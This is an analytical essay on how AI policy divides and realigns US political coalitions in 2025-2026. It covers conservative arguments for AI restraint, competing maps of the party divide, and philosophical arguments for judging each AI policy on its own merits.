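Left-wing critics associate the Future of Life Institute with Silicon Valley, but by 2026 it was also working with church leaders and Trump supporters. These conservatives had come to support restraining AI for different reasons.

Social conservatives usually come to AI safety through concern for children. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, opposes chatbots that act as children's companions, wants AI companies to be liable for harm, and fought federal preemption of state AI laws. In this view, parents are responsible for a child's upbringing, and a chatbot that poses as a friend competes with them for the child's trust. The law can restrict its sale to minors much as it restricts the sale of alcohol. The institute's *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* uses the group's own survey to argue that restraint is also good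 politics for Republicans.

Pope Leo XIV has given religious sceptics a broader argument. He said in May 2025 that he took his name partly from Leo XIII, who wrote about workers' rights during the industrial revolution, because AI raises new questions about human dignity, justice and labour. His encyclical *Magnifica humanitas* warns of the dangers of AI and of technology more generally. Conservative sceptics received it well, according to The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right*. But the pope is not an ally of either American party, and Catholic teaching on wages and unions has often appealed to the left.

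Some Christians object to the purpose of advanced AI as well as its effects. Fortune (2026) reports that many regard it as a "false god" and its pursuit as a kind of idolatry. Gebru and Torres, who write from the left, similarly describe the quest for AGI as an attempt to build something like a "machine-god". Secular safety advocates mostly worry instead that people could lose control of a powerful system. Many of them would be satisfied if engineers solved that problem completely, but someone who thinks it is wrong to create a superhuman mind would object just as strongly.

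### Workers and distrust of Silicon Valley

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri argues from the dignity of work. In a June 2026 essay, quoted in Tony's Kansas City's *Show-Me Senator Hawley Fighting AI* (2026), he called AI a tool that can be used for good or ill. He argued that whether it improves working people's lives depends on choices made now, and that the country cannot leave those choices to "the venture capitalists and the engineers in Palo Alto".

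Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser whose podcast has a large following on the populist right, puts it more harshly, warning of "technofeudalism", in which a few rich technology owners rule over everyone else. Many conservative sceptics also remember that during globalisation, leaders of both parties promised that trade would make the country richer, and that factory towns lost their employers.

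Bernie Sanders could accept most of this. A Republican would find it harder to say what should follow, because the obvious remedies for mass unemployment are redistribution, stronger unions or public jobs. The American Conservative concedes that the sceptics' proposals on labour are sometimes vague and that the question makes Republicans uncomfortable. Rules that require testing would not help much, since a model can pass every test for dangerous abilities and still replace everyone in an office.

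### States' rights and self-government

Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida made the states' rights argument in November 2025, when Republicans in Washington were again trying to block state AI laws. He wrote that taking the subject away from the states would subsidize Big Tech and stop states from protecting children, political speech and local supplies of power and water. He also called it federal overreach that denied people self-government. The argument had already attracted unusual allies in the fight against the ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate struck out in July 2025. According to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, the ban's opponents included Sanders, union leaders, strict religious conservatives and Bannon.

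States' rights is a principle about who should decide AI policy, so it doesn't favor any particular policy. A state could use its freedom to pass no AI rules at all, and the same principle protects California's SB 53, which a conservative in Florida may dislike. The principle is compatible with demands for federal approval of new models only if national law sets a minimum and leaves states free to add to it.

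The American Conservative's *The Right Needs AI Realism* describes AI as "a layer between citizens and reality itself", because people increasingly use it to search, read and judge what is credible. It argues that a republic needs citizens who can judge for themselves and officials who answer to them. The essay therefore calls for human decisions where someone's liberty or livelihood is at stake, audits of AI that exercises public power, and local consent to data centres. It rejects both accelerationism and halting the technology, and says the technologists now in the conservative coalition should be heard but not "enthroned".

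The essay applies this principle to Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department. Under that principle, a private supplier should not have a veto over an elected government, but the government should not use its purchasing power to remove ethical limits. This does not resolve the dispute, because someone still has to decide which limits stand.

### Shared policies and different reasons

The overlap with secular safety advocates was clearest in May 2026, when Humans First, a conservative group chaired by the former Tea Party leader Amy Kremer, sent Trump an open letter. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, asked for mandatory testing and government approval of potentially dangerous frontier models before release. They cited biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure, as a secular safety group would, but also used the language of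 the populist right, attacking "unelected elites" who experiment on the public.

About three dozen church leaders signed the request for government testing and approval, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of 'potentially dangerous' AI systems*. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* reports that Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute also signed. The request goes well beyond SB 53, which requires disclosure but not approval. It also worries other conservatives. The American Conservative warned against a "safety bureaucracy" and a "centralized speech regime".

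The table sets out where the conservative arguments and secular AI safety meet and where they separate.

| Conservative argument | Policy shared with many safety advocates | Where the reasons separate |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Liability for companies whose products cause harm | The main concern is childhood, not catastrophe |
| Religion | Limits on building superhuman AI | Some believers would object even if people could control it |
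| Workers | Less power for AI companies to set their own rules | A safe and reliable model can still take jobs |
| States' rights | Opposition to federal preemption | The principle also protects a state that wants no AI rules |
| Self-government | Independent audits and human control of important decisions | The fear is dependence on AI as much as its escape from control |

This kind of agreement on one bill may not extend to the next. For example, religious conservatives and safety researchers can both support testing before release. But if a company then offered a well-tested companion chatbot for ten-year-olds, many of the researchers would have no further objection, while the conservatives would want it off the market.

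### How much weight the populist right carries

The populist right gained little from its letter in the White House. On 21 May, three days after Axios published the letter, Trump called off an order that would have set up even voluntary government access to new models, saying he did not want to weaken America's lead in AI. In June he signed a voluntary framework, but not the mandatory approval that Bannon had asked for. People familiar with the administration told Axios in August that nobody in Humans First had any influence there (*AI scrambles the political map*, 2026). Conservative outlets were disavowing the group, and critics accused it of being a front aligned with the left.

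In Congress, by contrast, the sceptics gained ground during the autumn. In September, more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took AI's risks seriously. Raw Story described this as an unusually broad break with Trump. Soon afterwards, at a hearing on rogue AI, Hawley called for AI companies to be liable for harm, and Democrats praised him. Republican leaders stayed closer to the president. Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026) reports that Senate leader John Thune thought at least "light touch" regulation would eventually be needed, while Speaker Mike Johnson preferred a voluntary framework.

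Ambitious Republicans have noticed the change in mood. Vice President Vance, who had mocked "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris, was taking a half-sceptical line on AI by September 2026. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, called it an act, but one that other Republicans might copy as they prepared for politics after Trump. Even if it is an act, Vance evidently thinks some voters want to hear it.

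The midterm elections gave mixed evidence. Populist conservatives had no political action committee money of their own in the AI contests, according to Gage. A network funded by Anthropic backed several Republicans who shared their worries about big technology companies, and most of them lost, though Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. But Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, so AI may have had little to do with those defeats. The sceptics did better in local ballots, where voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 measures across ten states. However, opposing a data centre over electricity bills or land use does not imply support for testing models. AI has also not become the party's central quarrel since its defeat. Political Wire's *GOP Faces 'Civil War' Over MAGA Movement's Future* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that names Iran, the economy and immigration instead.

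Some safety advocates regard the part of the right that wants to shut down advanced AI as marginal, which is roughly correct for people in office. Bannon signed a public statement in October 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, but Sanders and Casar introduced the bill to ban it, and prominent Republican sceptics such as Hawley have focused on liability and other limits. The larger group on the right that wants AI restrained is not marginal. It includes senators and governors and has a large audience, although the tech right still has more money and better access to the president.

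## The view that AI divides both parties from within

Democrats are divided among themselves over AI, as the populist right and the tech right are. Some analysts conclude that AI is a cross-cutting issue, one that divides each party internally rather than one party from the other. In New York, for example, Governor Kathy Hochul, a centrist Democrat, and Kristen Gonzalez, a progressive state senator, worked together on the first statewide moratorium on data centres, but by August 2026 they disagreed about how far to take it. Axios reports that Hochul had ordered a one-year pause, while Gonzalez, who had earlier wanted three years, was touring the state to press the governor to sign the senator's bill.

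Political donors act as if they can win allies in both parties. Gage describes two rival spending networks, Leading the Future, which opposes state AI laws, and Public First, which Anthropic finances. Each has one committee for Democrats and another for Republicans. This is weak evidence that the parties are split, because businesses often give to both parties just to keep access to the winners.

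### Saunders's four groups

In *AIPolitics 18* (May 2026), the political scientist Kyle Saunders maps the division. He starts with a chart that plots economic views from redistribution on the left to free markets on the right, and social views from liberal at the top to conservative at the bottom. In 1960, the line that best separated the two parties' supporters was nearly vertical, because the parties differed mainly over economics. By 2024 it had turned about ninety degrees. Socially liberal "cosmopolitans", mostly college-educated, were above the line and voted Democratic, while "populists", mostly without degrees, were below it and voted Republican.

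AI divides both the left and the right into supporters and opponents, producing four groups.

| Group | Some of its members | Why Saunders puts them there |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats opposed to AI | Lina Khan, Bernie Sanders | Khan objects to concentrated corporate power, Sanders to the loss of jobs |
| Democrats friendly to AI | Gavin Newsom, New York legislator Alex Bores | Newsom vetoed California's stricter safety bill and signed SB 53; Bores proposed an "AI Dividend" to share the gains |
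| Republicans opposed to AI | Josh Hawley, Steve Bannon, Senator Marsha Blackburn | Hawley and Bannon attack the power of technology companies; Blackburn writes child-safety bills |
| Republicans friendly to AI | Marc Andreessen, David Sacks, JD Vance | Andreessen and Sacks want fast development and have had direct access to the White House; Vance championed speed in Paris |

Saunders warns readers not to take the angles literally, because he chose them to illustrate the argument and did not calculate them from data. He also says the map describes politicians, donors and policy staff, not voters, who ranked AI well below inflation, immigration and healthcare.

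An issue can divide each party internally and also separate the parties from each other, so disagreement within a party does not show that the parties agree on average. Suppose that 70 of every 100 influential Democrats oppose AI and 40 of every 100 influential Republicans do. Both parties are divided, but knowing a politician's party still helps to guess their view of AI. It would not help if the divide over AI were at a right angle to the divide between the parties. Saunders's own account suggests that it does help, since he says AI's supporters are a minority among influential Democrats but direct the administration's policy on the Republican side.

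The economist Arnold Kling, in *Comments on Kyle Saunders*, doubts that there is a new division. He thinks that only college-educated Democrats, who fear their degrees will lose value, care intensely about AI, and that opposition to it will join the left's existing causes. He predicts that the 2028 Democratic convention will boo anyone who speaks up for AI.

Saunders replied in *AIPolitics 19*, agreeing that AI was not yet dividing voters in a new way and admitting that his headline had oversold the map. He expects the division to reach voters if unemployment rises by about two percentage points and people blame AI, or if the revolt against data centres keeps spreading. If either happens and voters still don't sort themselves by their views on AI within an election or two, he will conclude that the division was only a quarrel among donors.

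Saunders proposed the midterms as a test of whether opposing AI wins votes for Democrats. According to Gage, two groups that campaign against the AI industry's political money opposed ten candidates, and all ten lost. But nine were Republicans in a very bad year for their party, so the result does not settle whether opposing AI wins votes. These groups also want to make the Democrats the party that stands up to the industry. If they succeed, AI will cut across party lines less.

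### Optimists and sceptics about regulation

Mehlman and Perault base their map on the history of technology politics, which they divide into four phases. In the 1990s, majorities in both parties admired internet companies, and the main contest was between new industries and old ones. Next came a more ordinary dispute between left and right over privacy and net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. Then populists in both parties turned against the largest technology companies. They argue that AI has begun a fourth phase, a contest between optimists and sceptics about regulation.

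Saunders counts antitrust campaigners among AI's opponents, far from Andreessen. But Mehlman and Perault put the Open Markets Institute, a leading antitrust group, on the same side as Andreessen's firm, because both fear regulatory capture. So they predicted in 2024 that large AI companies might join safety groups in asking for strict rules, while libertarians and antitrust progressives joined in opposing them.

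About half of this came true. Anthropic funds a campaign for binding rules, and in September 2026 both Sacks and liberal writers attacked the idea of exempting AI companies from antitrust law. But OpenAI's president funds the campaign against state rules, so the large companies have not all taken the same side.

Mehlman and Perault's main example of the new alliance is the British House of Lords report *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024), which cited Andreessen Horowitz and the Open Markets Institute together. They describe both warnings as evidence submitted to the committee that wrote the report, but only the firm's warning came from a submission. A footnote credits the institute's warning to *Monopoly Power Is the Elephant in the Room in the AI Debate* (2023), an article by Max von Thun, one of the institute's directors.

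The article suggests that the institute is not sceptical of regulation. Von Thun feared that AI companies would talk officials into "watering down regulation", whereas the investors feared rules that were too strict. He wanted governments to block mergers, stop dominant firms from discriminating against their customers, and consider forcing companies to separate their cloud computing businesses from their AI models. Andreessen Horowitz would probably think many of these measures would do more harm than the problem they are meant to solve.

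Von Thun and the investors do agree that rules which ignore monopoly could drive smaller firms out of business. The committee recommended that the government measure how new standards affect competition, have outsiders challenge draft policies, and publish proposed technical standards for consultation. An antitrust campaigner and a venture capitalist could both support those safeguards, even if they disagree about whether to break up Google.

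### Disagreements about facts and caution

Will Rinehart (2024), in *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, leaves parties out almost entirely. After about a dozen conversations with people worried about AI, he identified four disagreements:

- People in Washington think about AI in terms of laws and courts, while people in San Francisco think about safety and alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend.
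- People disagree about when AGI will arrive.
- They disagree about whether rapid progress after that point would make a catastrophe likely.
- They disagree about how cautious to be under uncertainty.

Rinehart explains the last of these with two ideas from economics. Acting early against a danger can keep options open, because some mistakes are impossible to undo. But delay means people go without whatever the technology would have given them. Rinehart favours speed, and thinks that if advanced AI reduces deaths, society should accept even large existential risks.

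If Rinehart is right, new evidence about what AI can do should change minds in both parties, which neither Saunders's map nor the split over regulation predicts. There was some sign of this in September 2026, when a group of Republican lawmakers broke with Trump over AI's dangers. In *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, Janssen (2026) notes that the month had brought stark warnings and disclosures of recent safety incidents. But an election was also approaching, so the lawmakers may have been responding to voters as much as to evidence.

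Rinehart's map also includes a legal problem that the others leave out. He thought California's SB 1047, the testing bill that Newsom later vetoed, probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A court could strike down such a law whichever party had passed it.

### The tech right's weak position

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, argued in *The Devil You Know* in autumn 2025 that the tech right might lose despite its money and access, because it brings the Republican Party hardly any voters. It contributes expertise, business connections and donations, while the Christian right brings voters in states the party needs. In his account, the tech right therefore gets its way on subjects that few people follow closely, and loses influence as the public starts to care about AI.

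Leicht also uses this to explain why Sacks attacked safety advocates more than populists who were far more hostile to technology. No Republican senator belonged to the AI safety movement, so attacking it carried no political risk inside the party. If Sacks had dismissed worries about jobs or children with the same scorn, he would have started a fight with powerful Republicans. Leicht accepts that old quarrels within Silicon Valley and the safety movement's own mistakes also played a part.

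He therefore predicted that political spending would not rescue the tech right. The cryptocurrency industry had frightened Congress by helping to defeat a few of the industry's critics, which worked because few voters cared about cryptocurrency and politicians lost little by giving in. But a politician can gain votes by defying the AI industry. By April 2026, in *Failing the Future*, Leicht thought the spending was already backfiring, and he expected populists on the left and right to put pressure on moderates in the 2028 presidential primaries.

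The results in 2026 support him only in part. Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered, according to Gage. But Bores, its best-known target and the author of New York's RAISE Act, lost his Democratic primary for Congress by 39 percent to 35. Gage reports that a committee linked to the network spent $8.2 million against him, while groups that favour safety rules spent $21.3 million on his side. Michael Bloomberg also put about $10 million behind the winner, a former aide, apparently for reasons unrelated to AI. The contest is therefore weak evidence that either side's money decides elections.

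Leicht's account also depends on what most Republican politicians do, and most of them fit none of Saunders's four groups. The American Conservative puts the overwhelming majority of elected Republicans in a loose middle camp that favours business and knows little about AI. They usually side with the tech right but will make easy concessions, such as asking data centres to pay more for electricity. If public anger grows, these politicians might change sides.

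Leicht does not want them to drive the tech right out, because he expects its replacements to be populists who understand AI less well. He adds that while Republicans stay divided, outsiders can work with one camp to block the other, which would be harder if the party united.

### Whether AI's opponents can form a coalition

Saunders himself raises the main objection to his map, that AI's opponents in the two parties agree on whom to blame but not on what to do. As a regulator, Khan sued to stop technology companies from buying their rivals. Hawley has focused on banning TikTok and changing Section 230, the law that shields websites from lawsuits over what their users post.

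A coalition whose members want different remedies can stop a law more easily than it can pass one. Its members can oppose a law together if they agree that it is bad, as Bannon and Sanders did about the ban on state AI laws, but to pass one they have to agree on a text. In a legislature of 100 members, for example, 30 might want antitrust action, 25 might want companies to be liable for harm, and 45 might want neither. The first two groups have 55 votes, so together they can defeat any bill that protects the industry, but neither can pass its own remedy unless the other prefers it to doing nothing.

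Some opponents of AI have already worked together across party lines. Mehlman and Perault point out that Hawley worked with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on antitrust, and Blackburn with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal on children's online safety. Saunders therefore probably exaggerates how far apart the remedies are. Hawley and Blumenthal have also proposed AI safety legislation together, although Leicht doubts that sponsoring a bill with little chance of passing shows how a politician would govern.

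In September 2026 Sanders and Bannon both attended the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference on AI's dangers that the Future of Life Institute held in Washington. Representative Greg Casar won loud applause there when he called for a ban on systems "too powerful for humans to control". But Janssen thought House members' speeches showed how divided Congress was, and she was still unsure how the shared anger would lead to action.

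Even opponents who care about the same harm can disagree. Gage finds that child-safety groups agree companies should answer for harm to children, and that some want companies to check users' ages. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and other civil liberties groups call this an identity checkpoint on the internet. One of these groups, the Center for Democracy and Technology, signed a letter against age checks with Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that usually wants less regulation. Trade unions are divided too, because construction workers want the jobs that data centres bring.

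A coalition is more likely to succeed when it forms around a specific remedy. Axios reports that Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, has been looking for common ground with libertarian Republicans on surveillance, including loopholes that let data brokers collect information about Americans. Libertarians tend to welcome AI and would not join a movement against it, but they have worked with progressives against surveillance for years and can support a privacy bill without agreeing with Casar about superintelligence.

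### A single line for and against AI

Dividing people into accelerationists and safety advocates can be as crude as dividing them into left and right. Saunders's map shows Bores as a friend of AI, although the accelerationists' network spent millions to keep him out of Congress. Bores welcomes the technology and wants its makers to follow safety rules, so he doesn't fit neatly as either a friend or an opponent. Anthropic is also hard to classify, because it builds frontier models and campaigns for binding rules on them. Saunders concluded that none of his four groups fit the company well.

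Other proposed dividing lines have similar problems. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) suggests dividing American politics into populists, now mostly Republican, and defenders of established institutions, now mostly Democratic. But it concedes that Trump's order against state AI laws does not fit this division, because a populist president sided with economic elites against consumer protections.

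*AI discourse analyzed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used AI to summarise the views of about 740 Twitter accounts from some 400,000 posts, and then grouped the summaries. It found five main groups. The first expects disaster, the second thinks good institutions and technical safeguards can make AGI safe, the third wants the most capable models possible, the fourth wants open-source models, and the fifth doubts the current approach to AI. The number of groups depends partly on the method, and people who post about AI are not typical of politicians. Still, a politician who wanted to please "the accelerationists" would have to choose between the third and fourth groups whenever a bill treated open and closed models differently.

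Chip exports divide people who otherwise agree about AI. Sacks and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, want American companies to be able to sell advanced chips to Chinese customers. The American Enterprise Institute and the Hudson Institute, another conservative think tank, are also friendly to AI but oppose the sales because they see China as a dangerous rival. The American Conservative found that AI enthusiasts and sceptics are also each divided over whether the government should own shares in AI companies.

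## The case for judging each AI policy on its own merits

People who agree about AI in general often disagree about a particular policy, such as chip exports. Some writers conclude that the camps are a poor guide, and that people should judge each proposal by whether it would do more good than harm. Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier, two Americans who work on AI policy, have argued this about AI. Philosophers, political scientists and economists made the general case earlier, with other issues in mind.

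### Ball and Frazier on the two camps

Ball was the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In *Turning a Blind Eye*, his October 2025 essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, he wrote that AI policy was "negatively polarizing" into accelerationists and "safetyists", meaning that people were choosing their positions mainly to oppose a group they disliked. He complained that this makes useful compromise impossible and narrows what people notice. Safety advocates were watching the accelerationists' political spending, and accelerationists were worrying about SB 53, which Ball thought mostly harmless and in many ways good. Both neglected the defenders of existing arrangements, who in his view nearly always drive politics. For example, a professional body that keeps AI out of its field might affect more people than SB 53 does without interesting either camp.

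Ball opposed SB 1047, California's testing bill, in 2024 and supported SB 53 a year later. He had grounds for a different answer, because SB 53 required less and new "reasoning" models had since impressed him with what AI could do. Anyone who sorts people by camp would have to say that he changed sides, despite those reasons.

Frazier (2026), in *The End of the AI Binary*, calls the choice between accelerationists and "doomers" false. He directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas and is a fellow of the libertarian Cato Institute. He wrote in May 2026, after Britain's AI Security Institute had found that a low-skilled attacker could use Anthropic's Mythos or OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 for extensive cyberattacks. Both companies had withheld the tools from general release. Frazier argues that a person can want the United States to lead in AI and to spread its benefits quickly, and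 still object to releasing such tools while hospitals and water systems cannot defend themselves.

He then divides the question of testing into legal authority, competence and duration. He thinks the president has no power to make companies submit their models for vetting, so Congress would have to pass a law. He would therefore accept compulsory vetting from Congress but oppose the same rule if a president imposed it alone. He also thinks the government's testers need more money and staff, and he wants expiry dates and regular reviews because both the models and the methods of testing them keep changing.

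Frazier's evidence concerns cyberattacks. It supports testing models for the ability to carry them out, but it is not a reason to ban superintelligence or to stop selling chips to China. This answers an accelerationist who might say that Frazier has joined the doomers, whom he defines as people who demand extensive testing before release.

### The argument in steps

Put together with the older and more general arguments, the position runs as follows:

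1. AI policy consists of many questions, and the answer to one usually does not settle the others.
2. Political camps combine their answers largely for social and historical reasons, such as which groups happened to become allies.
3. A camp that is right about one question can therefore easily be wrong about another.
4. Most policies have both benefits and costs, and people who are defending a side tend to overlook some of them.
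5. So anyone who wants to know whether a policy is a good idea should examine that policy, and nobody should be confident of a whole package because one camp supports it.

### Why political packages hold together

The brothers Hyrum and Verlan Lewis, a historian and a political scientist, argue in their book *The Myth of Left and Right* that no single principle connects the positions of the left or those of the right. Their introduction to the book in Zeringue's *Verlan Lewis & Hyrum Lewis's "The Myth of Left and Right"* (2023) contrasts two theories. According to the essentialist theory, people on each side share a basic philosophy and derive their positions from it. According to the social theory, which the brothers defend, people join a side first, adopt its positions, and then tell themselves a story about how the positions fit together.

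*The Myth of Left and Right: Hyrum Lewis Responds* offers three kinds of evidence. The first is historical, in that support for free markets was liberal in the time of Jefferson and Jackson but conservative in Reagan's, and support for military intervention abroad made the same shift between Woodrow Wilson and George W. Bush. The second comes from experiments in which people change their view of a policy when they learn where their party's leader stands. The third comes from surveys, which Lewis says show no correlation between, for example, support for abortion rights and support for redistribution, except among people who have learned to think in terms of left and right.

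He compares political loyalty to following a basketball team. Los Angeles Lakers fans may tell themselves that they love fast players, but they also cheer for slow ones because they play for the Lakers. In a recent example from AI policy, a Republican president signed an order against state AI laws, although conservatives have long defended states' rights.

The survey evidence is less clear than Lewis suggests. The philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi, who agrees with much of the brothers' case, cites research by Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban that found Americans' opinions on racial and economic issues correlate across the population. Opinions on religious issues such as abortion are more separate, which fits Lewis's example. All these opinions lined up strongly on one scale only among white Americans in roughly the top fifth for education and skills.

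Other critics accept part of the theory. When Hanson and the economist Bryan Caplan interviewed the brothers about *The Myth of Left and Right*, they agreed with much of it but still saw some merit in the essentialist view. Caplan called the social theory 85 percent true, while the brothers insisted on 100 percent. QOSHE's *The fiction at the heart of America's political divide* (2026), a copy of a Vox article, finds insight in the theory but denies that arbitrary alliances and tribal psychology are all that divide the two sides. A critic writing for Heterodox Academy points out that Lewis explains how Americans acquire their beliefs, which is a separate question from whether some principle connects the ideas themselves.

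The case for judging AI policies separately does not depend on the full theory. Even if Norberto Bobbio was right that left and right differ over equality, that principle gives little guidance on whether a laboratory should test a model's ability to help with biological weapons. It is more useful for deciding who should receive the profits from automation. Verlan Lewis also concedes, in Bet On It's *The Myth of Left and Right*, that some positions may be logically connected. He objects to placing hundreds of these small groups of positions on a single left-right line.

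### The odds of being right about everything

Joshi, in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* (2020), asks what a loyal partisan has to believe about the other side. He lists nine claims on subjects such as abortion, gun control, carbon taxes and the minimum wage. They are "orthogonal", meaning that a position on one does not commit a person to a position on the others. Yet people's answers to them are correlated. In a survey of 406 people recruited online, how respondents described their own politics correlated with their answer to every claim, with coefficients between 0.48 and 0.58. For comparison, Joshi notes that the correlation between the height and weight of male students is about 0.4.

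When the two sides give opposite answers to yes-or-no questions and one side is right 80 percent of the time, the other is right only 20 percent of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Joshi calls people on the second side "anti-reliable", and he thinks ignorance cannot explain why they are wrong so often. People who know no physics do badly in a physics exam, but they are guessing, so they don't agree with one another on the wrong answers.

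A single mistake can make someone reliably wrong about related questions. An engineer who uses the wrong figure for the moon's gravity will get every landing calculation wrong. Explaining how millions of people could be reliably wrong about questions as different as abortion, the minimum wage and carbon taxes is much harder. Joshi thinks it more likely that neither side is right about everything, and that people on both sides have seen a biased selection of the evidence or absorbed their group's opinions.

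Confidence in a package of policies should be lower than confidence in any one of them. Imagine that a party has an 80 percent chance of being right on each of the eight main AI policy questions, from testing before release to data-centre construction. If being right on one makes it no more likely to be right on another, the chance that it is right on all eight is 0.8⁸, or about 17 percent. Somebody who adopts the whole list would then have about an 83 percent chance of being wrong on at least one question.

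Now suppose one shared premise, such as a belief about how soon people could lose control of AI, decides four of the eight questions. That leaves five separate judgements, the premise and the other four questions, so the chance of being right on everything rises to 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. If one premise decided all eight, the chance would be 80 percent. Joshi accepts that his argument is weaker when fewer principles lie behind a party's positions.

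| Assumption | Separate judgements | Chance of being right on all eight |
|---|---|---|
| All eight questions are independent | 8 | 17 percent |
| One premise decides four of them | 5 | 33 percent |
| One premise decides all eight | 1 | 80 percent |

On average, the party gets 6.4 of the eight questions right in every case, but a shared premise makes its mistakes more likely to occur together. In the middle row, the party has a 20 percent chance of getting all four linked questions wrong, compared with less than 0.2 percent for four independent questions. Somebody who relies on one big premise about AI should therefore take particular care to check it.

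The 80 percent figure is invented, and generous for such a new subject. Even so, 80 percent is probably better than most people would manage alone, so the calculation gives no reason to reject the party's view on any single question. It does show that the package very likely contains a mistake, and the only way to find it is to look at each policy.

### Whether one side could simply be more reliable

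A partisan can reply that one side is more often right about politics. Joshi considers several versions of this claim, including that conservatives distrust experts and so go wrong wherever experts are right. He answers that conservatives are often closer than the left to economists' views on economic policy, and that more liberals than conservatives think astrology is scientific. The claim about experts would be harder to make for AI, because experts disagree widely about how dangerous it is.

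Joshi finds more promise in the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory that liberals care mostly about harm and fairness, while conservatives also give weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity. Conservatives could be wrong on many issues at once if those three extra concerns mislead people, and liberals could be if the concerns reveal something true. A partisan would have to show which is the case. Joshi also doubts whether the questionnaires behind the theory measure these concerns fairly.

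Hedden gives a different reply in *The Rational Partisan*, arguing that belonging to a cluster of opinion should make people more confident that they are right about everything. Imagine 10,000 people who think for themselves, each with a 60 percent chance of being right on each of eight questions. About 168 of them will get all eight right, and fewer will share any other particular set of answers. About 112, for example, will be right on everything except open weights. The correct set is therefore the most common one, and independent thinkers form a cluster around it. A second cluster can form when many people copy a leader who made some mistakes, and those people need not be worse than average at judging politics.

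In Hedden's model, someone at the centre of one of two such clusters has about a 50 percent chance of being right about everything, compared with less than 2 percent for an independent thinker picked at random. This answers Joshi's claim that a partisan must regard opponents as anti-reliable, meaning wrong more often than chance. It also shows that agreeing with a group is not in itself a sign of irrationality.

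Hedden's model supports partisans less on questions where the two clusters disagree. On those, he says, a person with no other evidence should be only about 50 percent confident of either answer. To be more confident, the person needs something that distinguishes the clusters, most importantly evidence about the policy itself, such as how a higher minimum wage affects employment. In the two-cluster version, a person who remembers copying a leader should even conclude that the other side is probably right. Hedden also suspects that the model is unrealistic in many ways. It requires a good number of people to think for themselves and do better than chance, which is a lot to assume about a subject as technical and unfamiliar as limits on model weights.

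### Pulling the rope sideways

The economist Robin Hanson has a practical reason for avoiding the usual sides. In *Policy Tug-O-War*, a 2007 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he imagines all possible policies as a space with thousands of dimensions. Political debate uses only a few of them, such as higher or lower taxes and more or less regulation. He compares these to ropes with a team at each end, and says most people show loyalty by picking a rope and pulling. He argues that someone who wants to improve policy should pull the rope sideways, by proposing a change that neither team has thought about. Few people will resist, and the chance of finding a real improvement is better because so few have looked there.

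Hanson uses taxation as an example. A reformer could keep total taxes and the share paid by the rich the same, and ask whether this year's tax should depend on last year's income, rather than whether taxes should be higher. Frazier's proposal to put expiry dates on AI rules is similar. People who want strict testing and people who want little could both prefer a rule that lapses unless Congress renews it. Another such question is who chooses a company's auditors. David Sacks and some safety advocates already agree that auditors should be independent.

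But accelerationists treated even SB 53, a disclosure law, as a threat, which is some reason to doubt that sideways pulls meet little resistance. Hanson partly expected this. He warned that most people translate any proposal into being for or against more of something and suspect the proposer of disloyalty if they can't, and that such proposals have more trouble winning support.

A later Overcoming Bias post, *To Oppose Polarization, Tug Sideways*, distinguishes tugging sideways from occasionally helping the other team. A surprising position may also be an attempt to build a new alliance. For example, a Republican who joins progressives against data centres may be looking for new allies.

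### Admitting the costs of a policy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn that people could lose control of AI, explains in his 2007 essay *Policy Debates Should Not Appear One-Sided* why the arguments about a policy should rarely all favor one side. The essay begins with another of Hanson's ideas, shops that could sell banned products. Yudkowsky replied that a poor mother of five would buy something like "Dr. Snakeoil's Sulfuric Acid Drink" for her arthritis and die. He meant this as a prediction that even supporters of the shops should accept, whatever they thought about freedom, but some people took it as an argument for regulation.

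A question of fact, such as whether life arose by natural selection, has one true answer, and good evidence should mostly favour it. But a policy has many consequences, and there is no reason to expect all of them to be good. For example, a ban on releasing powerful open-weight models would hinder criminals, but also a hospital that wants to keep patients' records on its own computers. Both effects are real whether or not the ban is wise, so judging it on its merits means acknowledging both.

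One way to practise this is to argue the opponent's case. Boeree's *Anti-debate Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball on AI policy* describes an event where Ball and Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, debated whether the government should regulate it. After an ordinary debate, each had to make the best case for the other's view, argue against his own, and look for proposals that combined the two.

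### Following a party for lack of time

Hardly anyone has time to study eight AI policies, let alone the hundreds of other subjects governments deal with. Woodard's *What's Wrong With Partisan Deference?* sets out the case for following a party before criticising that case. Citizens can think for themselves, suspend judgement, or rely on somebody else. Thinking for themselves is often impossible, and it can go badly, because beginners who do a little research quickly become overconfident. Suspending judgement on everything leaves the decisions to other people. So citizens should rely on somebody else, and several philosophers have argued that it is sensible to choose members of one's own party, because they probably share one's values. Someone who cares most about workers, for example, can let a party that cares about workers find out which policies help them.

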